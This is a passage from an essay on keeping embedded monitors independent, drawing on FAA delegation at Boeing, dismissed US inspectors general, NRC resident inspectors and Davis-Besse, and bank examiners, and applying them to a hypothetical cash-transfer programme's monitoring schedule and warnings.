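The alternating weeks gave the FAA something close to a back-check, and few regulators have as good a comparison between an implementer's employees and their own. But everyone at Boeing knew whose week it was and that the results would help to decide whether the company got its authority back, so staff had good reason to be careful and managers had good reason not to interfere. The trial is therefore weaker evidence of what will happen when deliveries are late and no decision is pending. A better long-term check would have FAA inspectors re-examine a random sample of aircraft that Boeing had already certified, without telling Boeing which ones.

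The FAA has retained more control over design work, which is separate from the certification of finished aircraft. When it approved the 737 MAX-7 in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said that it had itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, crew alerts and other safety-critical areas. The review took almost a decade, but much of that time was spent on technical problems and design changes, so the delay was not solely due to doing without Boeing's staff.

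A regulator that can't replace the company's staff with its own can at least insist on approving each appointment. It could reject a candidate who has just come from the production team, for instance, or who lacks the experience to argue with senior engineers. Approval alone is weak protection, however, because most of the pressure comes after the appointment. The regulator also needs a say before the company transfers a unit member, cuts his bonus or marks down his appraisal.

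Having regulators approve appointments takes up their time and slows hiring, and the company still pays the unit's members. Approving them may also make regulators defensive, since an official who approved a member may be reluctant to admit that the member was a poor choice.

Using the regulator's own staff avoids these problems, but a regulator that insists on signing every airworthiness certificate itself may give fewer early warnings. The certificate comes at the end of production, when faults are expensive to fix. With Boeing issuing certificates again, the FAA says its inspectors can spend more time finding risks earlier in manufacturing. AviationPros' *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates* lists some of this work, which includes observing critical stages of assembly and checking that employees feel safe reporting problems.

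In the cash-transfer programme, the ministry would employ the monitor, but the donor would have to approve her appointment and any change to her job. This arrangement suits a donor with no staff in the country, but not a programme in which the main worry is theft by the ministry's managers, because they would still set her workload and work in the next office.

### Dismissal: US inspectors general

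Inspectors general audit and investigate US federal agencies from inside. Paul Martin became inspector general of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid, in December 2023. On 10 February 2025, while the Trump administration was dismantling the agency, his office warned that the cuts had made it nearly impossible to monitor $8.2 billion in unspent humanitarian funds. It also warned that more than $489 million of food aid was at risk of spoiling or going astray.

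The White House dismissed him the next day. It told him in a two-sentence email that his position was "terminated, effective immediately", according to an AFP report in The Standard, *Trump fires USAID inspector general* (2025). The White House gave no reason (Fortune, 2025). The timing suggests a link with the report but does not prove one, especially as the administration had already dismissed many other inspectors general who had published nothing that week.

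On 24 January, President Trump removed 17 inspectors general, including those at all but two of the cabinet departments. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports that each received the same short email citing "changing priorities". Whether or not a report prompted any of these dismissals, they may make the remaining inspectors general more cautious.

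Under the Inspector General Act, the president must notify Congress 30 days before removing an inspector general and give a substantive reason specific to the case. Eight of the 17 fired inspectors general sued. On 24 September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that it was "obvious" that the president had broken the law, according to FEDmanager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General*. She refused to reinstate them because they had not shown irreparable harm. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her view that being unable to work for 30 days did not qualify. She also pointed out that if she reinstated them, the president could give proper notice and remove them again. The case continued over possible compensation, according to Particle.news' *Judge Rules Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General,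 Declines Reinstatement*.

Eight months after their dismissal, the inspectors general had won the legal argument but did not have their jobs back. The ruling also shows a problem with relying on the courts. The judge had to consider what harm the dismissed officials had suffered, but much of the harm from losing a monitor falls on the people who depend on her reports.

A duty to give notice and reasons slows a dismissal and puts the reasons on record, but it does not limit what those reasons may be. A fixed term with stated causes for removal also limits the reasons. The employer appoints the monitor for, say, 18 months and can remove her before the term ends only for causes listed in advance, such as misconduct, neglect of duty or leaking personal data, and not for an unwelcome report.

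For American federal posts, even this may not be enough. President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board even though the law protected her from dismissal without cause. A divided appeals court upheld her removal in December 2025, and the full court declined to reconsider it the following month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Labor Board Member Denied Full DC Circuit Review of Firing* (2026). At that point the Supreme Court had not yet decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to remove officials. Anyone drafting a similar clause for a federal post needs to check it against that decision. The dispute concerns the president's constitutional powers, so it does not affect a monitor who works for a charity or company under an ordinary contract.

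Another option is to require someone else's consent before the monitor can be dismissed. The government needed an advisory board's approval to remove Michael Abramowitz, the director of the broadcaster Voice of America, but tried to remove him without it. A district court blocked the removal, and the appeals court unanimously refused to suspend that order while the government appealed, as the Yale Journal on Regulation describes. Abramowitz ran an organisation rather than monitoring one, but he did better in court than the inspectors general. His case also shows how a government could get round such a rule, because dismissals had left the board without a quorum and it could not have voted on his removal. A programme that relies on an audit committee to protect its monitor should make sure that the ministry can't dismiss the committee's members first.

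Fixed terms also have drawbacks. A donor that appoints a poor monitor may have to keep her until the term ends, or spend months proving neglect. Incompetence and too much trust in the manager are both harder to document than misconduct. A short term limits the harm a poor monitor can do, but if the ministry decides on renewal, she may start to soften her reports as the end approaches. A single, non-renewable term avoids this problem, but the programme then loses an experienced monitor just when she knows it best.

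Compensation for early dismissal is a weak deterrent. If the monitor earns $5,000 a month and the ministry dismisses her six months into an 18-month term, paying her for the remaining year would cost $60,000. That is little to a ministry that wants to protect a $9.6 million programme from a damaging report. Her contract should therefore also let her keep her access to the records during a notice period and send a closing report straight to the donor, so that her findings get out even if she is dismissed. USAID's inspector general lost his job after his office had published its warning.

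Paying the monitor from outside the ministry will do little good if the ministry can still dismiss her. The Gujarat experiment addressed both pay and dismissal. Plants had to accept the auditor assigned to them and could not dismiss him to get a more favourable report, which may have mattered as much as the source of his fee.

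## Placing monitors on site and rotating them

Even if the ministry can neither pay the monitor nor dismiss her, a year in its offices may make her too trusting. The donor can limit her contact with staff, replace her after a fixed time, or send other people to review the same work. These measures either reduce what she learns or add to the cost. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978, and it changed several of its rules about these inspectors in 2025 and 2026.

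### The desk and the daily routine

The NRC had 119 resident inspectors at 57 locations in late 2024, or about two per site, according to its *Benchmarking*, a comparison with other agencies. They work for the NRC but live near the plant. Federal regulations require the plant's owner to give them free office space and the same access as regular employees. The owner must also make sure staff don't warn each other that an inspector is coming.

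The monitor in the cash-transfer office needs similar access. She should be able to open the live beneficiary database herself, because an extract shows only what someone chose to include. Her account should be read-only, which also removes the temptation to delete the duplicates. She should attend the weekly operations meeting but take no part in its decisions.

The monitor's hours also matter, because if she visits the payment centre every Tuesday morning, she will learn mostly how it works at that time. The NRC also stations residents at certain nuclear fuel plants, and its *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) says they should spend at least 50 hours a year inspecting at weekends, on holidays or late at night, and vary the times so that nobody can predict them.

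The social rules are stricter than in most offices. NRC (2022) discourages residents from joining social activities that involve plant employees, and requires them to tell their managers about any existing relationships with plant staff or contractors. This must be awkward in a small town where the plant is a large employer. If the monitor couldn't have lunch with colleagues, she would lose much of the informal knowledge that justifies having her there. A better rule might allow ordinary contact during working hours, forbid gifts, and require her to tell the donor about friendships outside work.

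### Supervising someone who works elsewhere

The NRC's manual defines objectivity as "free from both partiality and antagonism" towards the plant's owner and its employees. A monitor who has fallen out with the programme manager and now reads every mistake as fraud would fail this test, and so would one who covers for him.

NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, the March 2025 edition of these rules, relies heavily on the inspectors' managers. Managers should talk to resident inspectors several times a week, watch each one at work at least once a year where practicable, and record the inspector's objectivity in the annual appraisal. They consider, among other things, whether the inspector independently verifies information from the plant and how plant staff respond to the inspector's questions.

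Senior managers also ask people at the plant what they think of the inspectors. This can reveal a bully, but it also lets them complain about an inspector who is merely thorough. Under the manual, managers should therefore check whether a complaint is valid before acting on it. A donor should check complaints about the monitor in the same way, and should be at least as curious when ministry officials only praise her.

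Each resident must also spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. Someone who has seen only one plant may take its habits for normal practice, and a week elsewhere gives him something to compare them with. But it doesn't bring a new inspector to his own plant.

The NRC has trouble giving its resident inspectors exposure to other sites. Its measure of this was rated red, the worst rating, for 2025, according to Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*. Aird blames the government shutdown late that year, which also disrupted ordinary inspections, and expects the rating to recover. Monitors who leave visits to other sites until the last quarter risk missing them.

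### What the inspectors at Davis-Besse missed

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water had leaked through cracks, and the boric acid in it had eaten through the thick steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the pressure. The lining held, and nobody was hurt.

The NRC had inspectors at the plant throughout, and the resident inspector had access to evidence of the problem. A GAO report on the case reproduces a photograph of rust and boric acid on the lid as shown to the inspector during the refuelling shutdown in 2000, about two years before workers found the cavity.

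The NRC's own task force concluded that the damage was preventable. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports its findings that the NRC, the owner and the industry had failed to follow up on relevant experience at other plants, and that the owner had not ensured that safety problems got enough attention. The NRC had also failed to combine information it already had when it assessed the plant. In the inspectors' defence, there had been only two earlier cases of this kind of corrosion, both in 1987, and the discovery surprised the whole industry.

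An inspector might see rust and not press the matter for two reasons. He may have grown used to the plant and trusted its staff to clean up the rust, when a newcomer might have been more alarmed. Or he may not have known what the rust meant. Rotation would help with the first problem but not the second, because a new inspector with the same training would probably have made the same mistake. Rotation could even make things worse, since someone who had seen the lid at several shutdowns would be better able to notice that the deposits were growing.

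The second explanation would have worried Congress long before Davis-Besse. According to NRC (1999), Congress responded to a 1980 report on the resident programme with concerns that frequent contact might cost inspectors their objectivity and that a single inspector might not know enough to oversee everything at a nuclear plant. A monitor who understands payment systems may likewise miss a fault in how her programme measures poverty. She needs specialists to call on, and someone at head office who will notice when her report matches one from another district. Supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, had also seen some of its problems but did not press the bank hard enough about them.

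The task force made 51 recommendations, and NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* records that senior managers endorsed all but two. Another NRC rule, which the NRC revised its manual in 2005 to emphasise, bars inspectors from tracking or charting minor problems. The plant tracks them instead, although NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) lets inspectors include minor problems in a half-yearly review of trends. The rule keeps inspectors' attention on serious risks, but it fits uneasily with the Davis-Besse case, because a serious fault can look minor for years and the plant's owner had failed to take its safety problems seriously.

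### Examiners inside large banks

Large American banks also have examiners who focus on a single bank, often from desks inside it. After the financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the New York Fed's supervisors had not done more to prevent the crisis. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described examiners who deferred too much to the banks, and a culture inside the New York Fed in which staff sought consensus and were afraid to speak up.

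One person Beim interviewed said capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job. If that is typical, moving examiners every few years will not prevent it. Fear of speaking up is a separate problem, because an examiner's colleagues can soften his findings even if he stays independent of the bank. Beim urged the New York Fed to hire people who would challenge the prevailing view, even if they were disruptive.

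Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed, and the Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months. She sued, claiming that the Fed had dismissed her for refusing to change her finding.

The New York Fed rejected her account and said it had dismissed her entirely because of her performance, not because of any concern she had raised about a bank. A federal judge threw out the case in 2014 because the law she relied on did not cover her complaint, so the court never decided whether the Fed had been too soft on Goldman.

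Segarra had secretly recorded many hours of conversations, some of which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published in 2014. In one, after examiners had questioned Goldman about a deal, a colleague worried that tough questions might discourage the bank from disclosing such things in future, which is in effect the argument for a friendly board.

The case is weak evidence about bank supervision in general. It concerns one examiner and one bank, and journalists chose which recordings to publish. Her colleagues may also have been right about the policy. But a donor can still learn from it that disagreements between a monitor and her superiors need a written record, because without one outsiders can't tell whether the monitor was incompetent or her findings were inconvenient. If a superior changes a finding, the file should show the original wording, the new wording and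 the reason.

In late 2025, the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on processes and documentation. This should reduce trivial findings like the many that Indonesia's auditors produced. It may also make a finding like Segarra's harder for an examiner to press, since a missing policy counts as a documentation fault until it causes a financial loss.

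### When the same auditor returns

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands. The auditors checked working conditions against codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, pay and safety. Audit teams reported fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before. Teams with more training or experience reported more violations, as did teams that included a woman.

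These auditors visit only briefly, so familiarity can apparently affect reporting even without the daily contact of an embedded post. However, the data are observational. An audit firm might send the same person back to factories that cause little trouble, and a returning auditor may accept an arrangement that they investigated properly the first time.

The findings on training and experience complicate the case for rotation. A novice who replaces an experienced auditor won't be too familiar with the site, but may also lack the skill to find violations. The best replacement would be an experienced auditor who doesn't know the factory. This is easy to arrange if an organisation has many similar sites, but hard if only a few people in the country understand the system.

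### How long a posting should last

The NRC originally planned to move resident inspectors at least every five years. In 1983 GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* found that moving would cost each inspector an average of $7,700 beyond what the government paid. The NRC had not enforced the five-year rule because it feared that many inspectors would resign. GAO recommended that the NRC encourage moves without requiring them, while keeping the power to move individuals.

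The Commission has since lengthened the limit twice. In 1998 it settled on seven years because of "the realities of the budget situation" (NRC, 1998). In September 2025 it approved ten years because it was struggling to fill the posts, according to *Staff Requirements*, a memo by its secretary (Safford, 2025). Commissioner Christopher Hanson wrote in *Commissioner Hanson’s Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025) that he voted for the change because having to move at least every seven years made the posts hard to fill and keep filled.

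Neither decision cited evidence about how soon inspectors lose their objectivity. The Commission asked for a later assessment of the 2025 change, but only of its effect on recruitment and retention. The change could therefore be judged a success even if inspectors had become less willing to criticise their plants.

Staffing is still a serious consideration, because faults can go unnoticed when posts are vacant. Seven resident offices fell below 90% staffing in 2025, although Aird says this was an improvement. But the NRC's comparison with other agencies gives some reason to doubt that longer postings would solve the problem. The Department of Energy doesn't limit how long its representatives can stay at a nuclear site, and most spend their whole career at one facility, yet it has had to hire contractors to cover the work. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board dropped its limit on postings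 in 2022 and has also struggled to recruit.

The same comparison notes that none of the other agencies worried about their employees' objectivity. This is only mildly reassuring, because the NRC's staff relied partly on interviews with people from those agencies, and an agency that doesn't worry about familiarity is unlikely to look for it.

Longer postings preserve knowledge, but each extra year adds less. Suppose a new monitor needs four months to learn the cash-transfer system. In a 12-month posting, she is fully useful for eight months, or 67% of the time. That share rises to 78% in an 18-month posting and 89% in a three-year one. If a nuclear inspector needs a year to learn a plant, extending the posting from seven years to ten raises the share only from 86% to 90%. On these invented figures, loss of knowledge is a good reason not to move people every year, but it does little to support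 ten-year postings.

Repeat postings can undermine any time limit, since two consecutive ten-year postings would last 20 years. NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) investigated a complaint about an inspector who had completed a posting at one plant, worked at the NRC on matters involving its owner, and then taken a posting at a neighbouring plant with the same owner. The investigators found no breach of policy, but they did find that the rules were inconsistent. A 2024 change let senior managers approve several postings at the same plant, even consecutive ones, while a separate chapter of the manual still set a seven-year maximum. Under the NRC's 2026 rules for fuel plants, residents should not normally return to the same facility, even after working elsewhere in between.

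A donor can avoid this confusion by counting total time with the ministry rather than time in a particular job. Similarly, under the NRC's fuel-plant policy, promotion from resident to senior resident does not restart the count.

Longer postings matter less if other people also inspect the site, but at American nuclear plants those outside inspections are being cut. On 25 March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted for changes that, together with others under way, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC kept two resident inspectors at each plant but reduced inspections by regional staff. Residents will take over some areas that regional specialists used to cover, and a team of engineers will inspect every three years instead of every year.

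The NRC justifies the cuts by pointing to the improved performance of American plants since 2000 and to advances in technology. It may be right that inspectors were finding little in many of those hours. But residents can now stay longer at a plant while fewer outsiders check the same equipment. Davis-Besse showed how much can depend on someone recognising what a resident has seen. As a partial remedy, residents may use the hours they save to join team inspections or inspect other plants. That would give them more to compare their own plant with, provided their managers send them.

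### Moving to a job with the ministry

A limit on postings makes a job at the ministry more tempting, because the monitor has to look for new work. A cooling-off rule bars her from taking such a job for a fixed period after she leaves. In the United States, someone who served as a bank's senior examiner for at least two months of their final year with the regulator may not take paid work from that bank for a year after leaving. The rule covers consulting as well as employment, so a bank cannot avoid the ban by calling its new recruit an adviser.

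A year's delay makes a job at the ministry less tempting to the monitor, but the ministry could still promise to hire her in month 13. Her contract should also require her to tell the donor as soon as anyone at the ministry mentions a job, and to stop work on her report until the donor decides who will finish it. She can work for anyone else during the year, so she can still earn a living.

These rules may put off good candidates, especially in a country where the ministry employs most of the specialists. They may also be unnecessary for some monitors, who will be tougher because they want to show a future employer how capable they are. A donor could shorten the ban for junior staff who had no say over the report. Companies sometimes want cooling-off periods to protect trade secrets. This is the main reason *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests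 them for evaluators inside AI developers, along with supervision and physical separation from unrelated work.

### A schedule for the cash-transfer programme

Overlapping postings preserve some of the knowledge that rotation would otherwise lose. At fuel plants, the NRC typically allows about three months of overlap between the old and new resident inspectors, though it concedes that sudden departures often make this impossible. Overlapping 18-month postings could also work over three years in the cash-transfer programme, with a second reader who visits from outside.

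| Months | Monitors on site | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | First | Regular monitoring |
| 16–18 | First and second | Handover |
| 19–30 | Second | Regular monitoring |
| 31–33 | Second and third | Handover |
| 34–36 | Third | Final report |

The second reader is an experienced monitor who has never worked with the ministry. He visits for three days each quarter, picks some of the files himself, and reads the monitor's notes alongside her draft report. He should ask about anything that appears in the notes but not in the draft. He is also the most likely to ask why everyone accepts that one district always uploads its list late. Someone else should replace him every year or so, before he too gets used to the late uploads.

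The main danger in a handover is that the departing monitor passes on her opinions as well as her knowledge. If she tells her successor that a clerk is completely reliable, her familiarity with the clerk will still affect the monitoring after she leaves. The new monitor should therefore spend her first two weeks checking a sample of records and writing down whatever looks odd, before she reads the old reports. Some of it will have an innocent explanation, which her predecessor can then give her.

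The donor should also tell her about unresolved complaints. Under the NRC's *Senior Resident Inspector Site Turnover Checklist* (2018), the incoming inspector discusses open allegations, and those from the previous two years, with his own manager at the NRC. He would therefore still learn of an allegation that his predecessor had played down.

At $5,000 a month, one monitor at a time would cost $180,000 over three years. The two overlaps add $30,000, and 36 days of a second reader at $400 a day add $14,400, for a total of $224,400. The 1% levy on the programme's payments would raise $288,000 over the same period, leaving $63,600 for travel, specialists and back-checks.

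A smaller programme that can't afford the overlaps should probably shorten the handover before dropping the second reader, because a departing monitor can leave good notes but can't read her own reports with fresh eyes. If it can't pay for either, it could exchange monitors with a similar programme for a week each year. Each programme would then both send and receive a visitor, whereas the NRC's residents only go elsewhere.

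## Warning implementers early without designing the remedy

Rotation and outside readers limit how far a monitor comes to trust the staff, but even a new monitor can lose her independence if she tells the manager how to fix a fault that she will later report on. If the fix fails, she has to criticise her own idea in her report. She can avoid most of this problem by warning the manager about the fault and letting him choose the remedy.

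### What to put in a warning

A warning should state the fault, the standard it breaches and the likely consequence. In the cash-transfer programme, the monitor could write: "Six hundred households seem to appear on the list twice. The programme's rules allow one payment per household. If all 600 are real duplicates, the ministry will overpay by $12,000 in week six and again every month after that."

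Naming the standard shows that the warning is more than the monitor's preference. If she can't point to a rule, a contract term or a target, she is probably giving advice, and she should say so to the manager. A named standard also lets whoever audits the result test the corrected list against the rule instead of the monitor's idea of a good list.

The consequence shows the manager how urgent the matter is. The monitor should also give the date after which correction becomes expensive, which here is the date of the first payment, and say how sure she is. The words "seem to appear" matter here because some of the 600 may be separate families.

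Audit findings usually also include the cause, which needs more care because it often implies a remedy. If the monitor writes that duplicates arise because the registration form has no space for a family's previous household number, she has in effect told the manager to add one. She can report a cause when she has evidence for it, but she can send a warning before anyone knows the cause.

The manager then decides what to do, and someone records the manager's name, the date, the choice and the reason. "Agreed at Tuesday's meeting" isn't enough, because the monitor was probably there too and the note doesn't show who decided. The person who decides should also have the authority to do so. If the clerk who compiled the list deletes 600 entries because the monitor looked worried, no one with that authority has made the decision.

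Finally, someone other than the monitor audits the result.

If the manager asks the monitor what she would do, she can tell him what other programmes have tried and what went wrong. This informs his decision without making it for him. The inspector general of the US National Science Foundation did something similar in March 2023, after Congress had let the agency use a flexible type of agreement that is exempt from many of the usual rules on grants and contracts. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2024), the office summarised 19 findings from eight earlier reports by four inspectors general, for the agency to use as it wrote its own policies.

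Some faults have only one sensible remedy, so describing the fault reveals the remedy. Even then, the monitor loses little by letting the manager give the order. A ministry that is paying dead people should stop, for example, but the manager may know that one recipient listed as dead is a widow collecting under her husband's number.

The argument is stronger when the manager can't tell a good option from a bad one. A list of options is then of little use to him, and he will probably pick whichever the monitor seems to prefer. In that case, the donor should pay for a separate adviser, who can design the remedy without having to judge it later.

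### What the auditing standards allow

The American government auditing standards allow auditors to give routine advice during an audit, but more substantial work, such as building a database for the organisation, counts as a non-audit service. Auditors must determine whether such a service would threaten their independence before they provide it, according to *Understanding Non-Audit Services and Auditor Independence Threats*, a Graduate School USA training lesson for government auditors.

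ORBA's *Connections for Success*, an accounting firm's guide to the 2018 edition, explains that the organisation's management must take on all management responsibilities and assign someone with suitable skills, knowledge and experience to oversee the service. The Journal of Accountancy notes that one sign management can do this is being able to recognise a material error in the work. This test is also useful for an embedded monitor. If she proposes a rule for matching names and nobody at the ministry could spot a serious mistake in it, the manager's approval is a formality and she has in effect made the decision.

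Some tasks belong to management, however capable its staff are. Under the standards, auditors may not decide which of their own recommendations the organisation will carry out, and they may not accept responsibility for designing or maintaining its internal controls. A check for duplicate households is an internal control, so the monitor can test it and report that it doesn't work, but she shouldn't take charge of writing a new one.

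GAO doesn't set a fixed waiting period between advising an organisation and auditing it, but considers whether the two overlap. The Journal of Accountancy gives the example of a firm that prepares accounting records and can't reduce the resulting threat to its independence to an acceptable level. The firm should not prepare those records during the period its audit covers or while the audit is under way. Auditors must also consider the effect of services they provided earlier. If the monitor rewrote the registration form in March, an audit of that year's registrations would include her own work.

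Internal auditors follow different rules. The Institute of Internal Auditors, their professional body, brought its Global Internal Audit Standards into force in January 2025. *Standards Update*, a comparison of the old and new texts, quotes the new definition of internal auditing as an "assurance and advisory service". Advice is therefore part of the job, and the standards concentrate on keeping it from biasing later audits.

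Standard 2.2 took over the old requirements on combining assurance with consulting, according to Wolters Kluwer (2024). It presumes that auditors lack objectivity when auditing an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. Auditors who only advised on the activity have no fixed waiting period, but the head of internal audit must confirm that the advice does not impair objectivity and choose the staff for the audit accordingly.

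An internal auditor who managed household registration until June therefore could not normally audit it before the following June. A colleague who only told the manager that registration was going wrong could audit it at once, if the head of internal audit agreed. It is harder to decide whether an auditor who wrote the registration procedure but never ran it could audit registration. The standard leaves that decision to the head of internal audit, who may be short of staff and inclined to say yes.

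A twelve-month wait may also be too short. A matching rule can stay in use for a decade, and a monitor who wrote one would still be judging her own work if she audited it in the third year. A donor could instead bar monitors from auditing any control they designed for as long as the programme uses it. This would cause little disruption in the cash-transfer programme, where each monitor leaves after 18 months anyway.

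### Reviewing American programmes before launch

In 2020 the US government paid out pandemic relief quickly and with few checks. Applicants for one unemployment programme only had to certify that they were eligible. Lenders made about 1.7 million loans worth $343 billion in the first 14 days of the Paycheck Protection Program, which supported small businesses. Michael Horowitz told senators in March 2022 that there had been "few, if any, controls" on these funds (*Statement of Michael E. Horowitz*). He chaired the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a group of 21 federal inspectors general whom Congress had asked to coordinate oversight of the money.

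When Congress approved another round of relief in March 2021, the White House tried to involve the inspectors general earlier. Gene Sperling, who coordinated the new spending, asked why he would want to read their views only after he had done something wrong. His team and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) began holding what they called Gold Standard meetings before programmes launched.

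OMB called a meeting when an agency created a programme, or when extra money led it to change an existing one substantially. The agency's officials answered OMB's questions about the programme's design, fraud controls and reporting. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee's *Blueprint for Enhanced Program Integrity* (2025) describes how the committee and the agency's inspector general then pointed out what earlier audits had found. OMB had held about 25 of these meetings by March 2022. Horowitz counted 426 pandemic relief programmes, many of them already running, so most never had such a review.

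OMB made the practice general guidance in December 2021. In memorandum M-22-04, *Promoting Accountability through Cooperation among Agencies and Inspectors General*, Young and Miller (2021) told agencies to repeat the approach for all significant new programmes. They also listed questions for agencies to explore with their inspectors general: how the agency will verify eligibility before it pays, how it will check recipients' identities, and which risks it has accepted to pay people quickly.

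Questions like these suit an early warning because the agency has to supply the answers. The question about accepted risks is especially useful because it gets the agency to state its decision before anything goes wrong. If an official has chosen to pay within two weeks and accept some fraud, the inspector general can later criticise that choice or how the agency carried it out, and nobody can claim that the risk was overlooked.

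Young and Miller go further in another passage of the memorandum, suggesting that when agencies deliberately take on more risk, they discuss effective practices for managing it with their inspectors general. Inspectors general are still giving information when they describe what has worked elsewhere, but they have started to design the programme if they help choose among the practices.

#### What the meetings changed

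The clearest example concerns disaster loans to small businesses. Miller (2022) reports in *Written Testimony of Jason S. Miller* that OMB reviewed the loan programme with the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee before the maximum loan rose to $2 million, and that the review led to new controls, including safeguards against suspicious internet addresses and additional eligibility checks. The committee also credits the meetings with better sharing of state unemployment data with federal officials fighting fraud.

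All of this comes from people who ran or attended the meetings. Miller, the OMB official who was responsible for them and had co-signed the memorandum, told senators that they had "significant effects on program design and financial controls", but he gave no estimate of how much fraud they had prevented. Any improvement in the loan programme could also be partly due to a law Congress had already passed at the end of 2020, which let the government tighten the programme's controls. Comparing programmes that had a meeting with those that did not would also be hard, because OMB chose the new and heavily altered ones, which were probably riskier to begin with.

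In April 2022, OMB extended the approach to spending under the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act in a second memorandum, M-22-12. It requires agencies to meet with OMB and their inspectors general to work on reducing risks, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee's *Blueprint for Enhanced Program Integrity* (2024) places the meeting in the design phase, when changing an application form may still cost almost nothing.

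Inspectors general also began to publish short, early reports. The Interior Department's inspector general issued one in July 2022 on a $4.7 billion programme to plug abandoned oil and gas wells. The inspector general pointed out that plugging a well could cost from $2,400 to $227,000, and that the number of documented wells had risen by half in two years. Officials could see from these figures that their estimates were shaky, but the report did not specify which wells to plug.

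The IBM Center for The Business of Government warns, however, that these quicker reports may not always be compatible with the standards for full audits, and that they don't replace audits. Readers need to know whether they have a quick report or a full audit.

#### What inspectors general said about their independence

The pandemic committee's chair argued in January 2023 that the meetings did not compromise anyone's independence or conflict with GAO's standards. He said the ground rules were that inspectors general were there to ask hard questions and "weren't giving the Good Housekeeping stamp of approval" (an American magazine's seal for consumer products) to any programme. The committee adds that inspectors general recommend improvements but don't carry them out or make policy for their agencies.

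The IBM Center for The Business of Government agrees that a review ends without a seal of approval and that agency officials remain responsible for decisions. It also warns that unclear roles could threaten the inspectors' objectivity. Laguarda (2021) argues in *Challenges to the Independence of Inspectors General in Robust Congressional Oversight* that inspectors general become less independent when their work expands to parallel their agencies' own regulatory programmes. He was writing about their wider role, not these meetings, and asking questions about fraud controls is much more limited than running a parallel programme. But the risk would grow if agencies came to rely on the inspectors for their fraud planning.

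The ground rules are sensible, but they deal mainly with what an inspector general says. Suppose an inspector general attends a meeting and doesn't notice a serious flaw in the design being discussed. Two years later, her office finds the flaw in an audit. Even if nobody claims that she approved the design, the report will make her look careless, and she may prefer to describe the flaw as something that emerged later. The simplest protection is to have different staff do the audit and to put a note of the meeting in the file so that readers know who was there.

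OMB itself was a less obvious weakness. It hosted the meetings, and its deputy director for management is the executive chair of the inspectors general's council. The Congressional Research Service's *OMB Issues New Guidance on Agency Engagement with Inspectors General* (2022) noted that the memorandum would stay in effect under later presidents unless OMB changed or revoked it, but that agencies might comply unevenly if OMB didn't make it a priority. The report added that a future OMB could issue guidance that discouraged cooperation.

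In 2025 OMB used its control of funding instead. Senators Collins and Grassley (2025) wrote on 29 September to ask why it was withholding the coming year's money from the council and the pandemic committee. OMB restored the council's funding in November, but only until 30 January, according to Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025). Good ground rules for a meeting can't protect an inspector general from an office that controls the money, so a donor should ensure that whoever convenes such reviews has no control over the monitor's budget.

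### Site monitors in Afghanistan

Monitors for the Afghanistan Reconstruction Trust Fund, which the World Bank managed for a group of donors, visited sites during construction and warned builders of faults so that the people responsible could correct them. Construction suits this method because the standard is usually in the drawings. A monitor can report that a beam is thinner than the design requires without suggesting how to strengthen it.

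The US special inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction nevertheless criticised the fund's monitoring in 2018. A monitor can warn builders well and still report poorly to donors, because the two need different information. A builder needs to know that a particular beam is too thin, while a donor deciding whether to keep paying needs to know how often beams are too thin, whether the builders corrected them, and whether anyone is using the school.

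### When a warning sounds like an order

Colombia's Comptroller General, who audits public spending, had the power to warn officials about risks to public money before they acted, until the Constitutional Court struck it down in 2015. The constitution provided for audit after the event, and the court regarded the warnings as a form of joint administration, in which the auditor helps run what he audits.

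Officials could in principle ignore a warning from the comptroller, but the comptroller could also hold them personally liable for losses. An official who ignored a warning and then lost money would have been in an awkward position, so many would presumably have treated the warning as an order. Officials are less free to disagree with an auditor who has more power to punish them, even if the auditor writes politely.

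But a comptroller who may act only after the money is gone will often recover very little of it. In 2019 Colombia amended its constitution to bring the warnings back with limits. They are exceptional and non-binding, and they are recorded in a public warning system. They must not amount to joint administration or question whether an official's decision is wise.

The rule against judging whether a decision is wise resembles the distinction between pointing out a fault and proposing a remedy. Under this rule, the comptroller could warn that a road contract has no budget, but could not say that the city would be better off with a tram.

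A donor's monitor has some of the comptroller's power, since a bad report could end the programme. She should therefore tell the manager that he can reject any remedy she mentions, and that her report will assess the result, not whether he took her advice. He may not believe her until he has rejected a suggestion and seen the next report.

### Two warnings about the 600 households

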